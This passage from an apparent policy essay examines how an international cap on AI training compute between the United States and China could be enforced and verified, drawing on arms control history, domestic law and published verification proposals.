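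American local governments respond to similar incentives. Many US air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule published in advance. Eric Zou used satellite data in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) to show that the air was dirtier on days without readings.

### Companies that evade the rule, and leaders who do

A company could also hide a large training run by splitting it across sites. A hundred separate clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million. If engineers could make them work together efficiently, the clusters would pass the cap in about two weeks, although each would look legal by itself. Slow connections between the sites make this difficult, but techniques for training across sites are improving.

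Internal oversight might not stop such a scheme, especially in Chinese technology companies, where review boards often lack the independence to challenge managers. In 2023 outside security researchers found that the shopping app Pinduoduo was exploiting flaws in Android phones to reach users' private data. Western companies cheat too. Independent road tests led to the discovery that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests. Outsiders could obtain and examine both products, but they could not do that with a training run inside a guarded building.

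Civil nuclear power is a more encouraging example. China's nuclear safety regulator is part of the environment ministry, yet the country has built dozens of reactors without a known major accident. Competent staff and support from the leadership seem to have mattered more than formal independence.

International inspection deserves less of the credit. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check whether nuclear material has gone missing, and the agency reviews reactor safety only by invitation. China is also a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so like the United States it chooses which facilities to open to IAEA inspectors. If each government could choose which data centres to open to inspectors under a compute cap, it could leave out the ones that mattered most.

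Foreign partners sometimes notice problems that inspectors miss. In 2021 the public learned from CNN about damaged fuel rods at the Taishan nuclear plant in southern China, after a French company involved in the plant asked the US government for permission to use American technical help. Similarly, a data centre with foreign engineers or customers might be harder to misuse in secret.

None of these domestic checks would expose a violation that China's leaders had ordered. Those leaders would have less to lose by breaking the agreement if Chinese factories could make all the advanced chips the country needed, because foreign governments could no longer punish China by cutting off its supply. American leaders have less reason to fear that punishment now, because their companies already have access to the best chips.

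### From signature to data centre in the United States

| Step | Who must act | What they could gain by not acting | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the cap into a domestic rule | President and Congress | Donors' support, a bigger lead over China | Voters, the press and foreign governments |
| Count the chips | Commerce Department and cloud companies | Protecting trade secrets and classified customers | Suppliers, power companies, journalists |
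| Approve training runs | A regulator that does not yet exist | Avoiding lawsuits and pressure from the White House | Congress, rival companies |
| Inspect data centres | Federal inspectors | Fewer disputes with owners and local politicians | Employees, residents |
| Report what the chips are doing | The company | A better model than its competitors have | Employees, outside evaluators |

An American president who signed the cap would need legal authority to order companies to obey it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorized him to do so. In 2008 the Court held that some treaties need an act of Congress before American courts will enforce them. The Shenzhen understanding, which is not a written promise, gives no agency power over companies.

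Existing federal policy is voluntary. The Hoover Institution points out that Trump's June 2026 order explicitly says it must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. The government's testing centre examines models that companies give it, so it might never learn of a forbidden training run. Even OpenAI, one of the largest developers, calls voluntary commitments insufficient and asks for a lasting federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

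State laws would not fill the gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills on advanced models have failed while more moderate ones have passed. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the proposed cap, and does not require permission to train. It does protect employees who report serious dangers, which could help expose a violation. In December 2025, Trump issued an order intended to override state AI laws. If he succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, the country could lose that protection for employees.

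The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has published a stronger federal plan, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (ARI, 2026). It proposes binding standards, penalties, government examinations and emergency orders that a court could quickly review. It would also leave states free to legislate on subjects without a clear link to national security. States could still be reluctant to cooperate on the cap. Many use tax breaks to attract data centres, and Washington cannot constitutionally order state officials to enforce a federal programme.

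Court review protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it could also delay enforcement. If a judge took a week to hear both sides and suspended an order to stop a training run in the meantime, a company with 10,000 H100s could finish the run. The law could avoid this by requiring approval before training starts, so that a delay in court would also delay the run.

Congress might also write exemptions into the law. Its 1998 law carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an international inspection on national security grounds. The Senate had already insisted that inspectors' samples could not leave the country for analysis. A similar exemption from the compute cap could cover any data centre doing work for the Pentagon, and China would probably claim the same right.

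### Showing enough without showing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of cheating, which governments often blame for the failure of arms control, only partly explains it. A government could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it refuses because they would also learn things that could help an enemy. Checks therefore have to be likely enough to detect cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it learned than to keep the agreement.

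Suppose cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 70 percent. That threshold and the percentages in the table are invented to show how the result can change.

| What the agreement limits | Chance of detection without inspections | Highest chance the inspected side can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships | 90% | Not relevant | Agreement without inspections |
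| Training in an open country | 50% | 85% | Agreement possible with inspections |
| Training in a closed country | 30% | 60% | No agreement |
| Training in a closed country, using meters that reveal little else | 30% | 80% | Agreement possible with inspections |

History offers examples of all three results. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections because spies could see a battleship under construction. They did not agree on similar limits for aircraft, which factories could build for civilian or military use. Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

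The 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles included inspections. The United States had earlier demanded access to almost any missile site, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. American officials instead proposed a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

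Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more damaging to a closed society than to an open one. In a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, inspectors learn less that they didn't already know. Where the government controls the news and the armed forces run the sites, inspectors may discover corruption, economic weakness or disagreement within the leadership. Even so, democratic Britain resisted inspections between the wars, partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had.

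Equal inspection rules for AI could seem unfair to both China and the United States. China can learn much about American data centres from company accounts, planning applications, journalists and former employees. The United States would need inspectors to learn as much about Chinese ones, and China might object that those inspectors would see too much of its state. American companies have more advanced methods, so an inspector who saw their code could help Chinese developers catch up, and the United States might object to exposing that technology.

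*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and AI is part of too many other activities. It argues that limiting superintelligence alone has a better chance, because a race to build it would be self-defeating. Leaders who accepted that argument might tolerate more exposure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) noted that governments gave AI security too low a priority to accept checks as costly as those for nuclear weapons, though this could change as the danger became clearer.

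Political change can also make governments more willing to accept intrusive checks. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that a government that is certain its rival will cheat has no reason to sign an agreement. If upheaval in the rival's politics makes the government less certain, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with strong monitoring. Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's political troubles, including the Republican losses in the 1986 midterms, a year before the missile treaty. Chinese officials could draw a similar conclusion from the elections of November 2026. Unpredictable US politics make an existing agreement less durable, but if Vaynman is right, they could also give Beijing a reason to try a new one.

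### A signature without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons without providing for inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, and many Western officials thought such weapons had little military value, so Western governments did not insist on inspections.

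The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian research. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work needed the same equipment as vaccine production, so satellite pictures of the buildings proved little.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away the records of local doctors who had seen the victims. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Convincing evidence of the wider biological weapons programme reached the West only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected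 to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had come into force 17 years earlier (cited in Finke).

Inspections might have exposed the programme sooner. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, although their hosts denied everything. The convention still has no inspectors, and a closed society is only part of the reason. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of visits and declarations, saying it would endanger national security and companies' confidential information. American AI companies could raise the same objection.

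A compute cap should be easier to check than a ban on germ weapons, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Research on better training methods would be harder to check, more like the Soviet case, because a small team can do it in an ordinary office.

### What the proposals assume about politics at home

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to limit this research as well as the size of training runs. They estimate that each year developers need about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. After five years under a fixed cap, a permitted run could therefore match one that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so the draft would have officials interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

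How well those methods work depends heavily on the society where officials use them. A Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors could face charges of revealing state secrets. In the United States, a researcher could argue in court that a ban on publishing methods violated the constitutional right to free speech.

The draft leaves the search for chips to each country's police and intelligence agencies, then relies on foreign intelligence and inspections to check their work. The United States and China would each have a veto over important decisions, but the head of a technical body could lower the cap for 30 days in an emergency. Beijing could order its ministries to apply the change at once, but American companies might not have to comply with it. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, did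 not automatically become American law. Congress would have to give a domestic agency the power to adopt such changes quickly.

The proposal assumes that both countries' leaders have become alarmed enough about superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

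Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrate on methods of verification. They assume strong political will and a major role for governments in AI projects. Government involvement makes violations harder to detect, because a state can hide a project better than a company can. The assumptions also leave out much of the domestic problem, such as a company that sues its regulator or a mayor who protects a local data centre.

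Some of the report's methods could reduce how much inspectors need to see. One would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the far larger flow of data that the groups would need to train a model together. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and watch the site, but would not need the company's code. The report also describes a tamper-resistant processor that could monitor a chip's work without revealing it, and estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Most of the other methods need years of development, so governments that started only in a crisis would have to rely on inspectors with broad access.

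Finke assumes much less cooperation, with governments complying mainly to protect their reputations. The agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension if governments could not agree on conditions for relaxing the cap. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy those conditions whether or not AI has become safer, while others may try to keep the limits in place after the danger has passed. But Finke does not explain how a government would control its own companies in the meantime. If reputation is the main reason to comply, a violation that nobody discovers does a government no harm, so the secrecy of each system matters even more than in the other two proposals.

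Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and expects the most important decisions to be made within each country. He recommends safety exchanges instead. American officials would not have to take Chinese assurances on trust in these exchanges, because they could judge from detailed technical discussions whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Checking whether a particular data centre is complying with a limit would require something more than these discussions.
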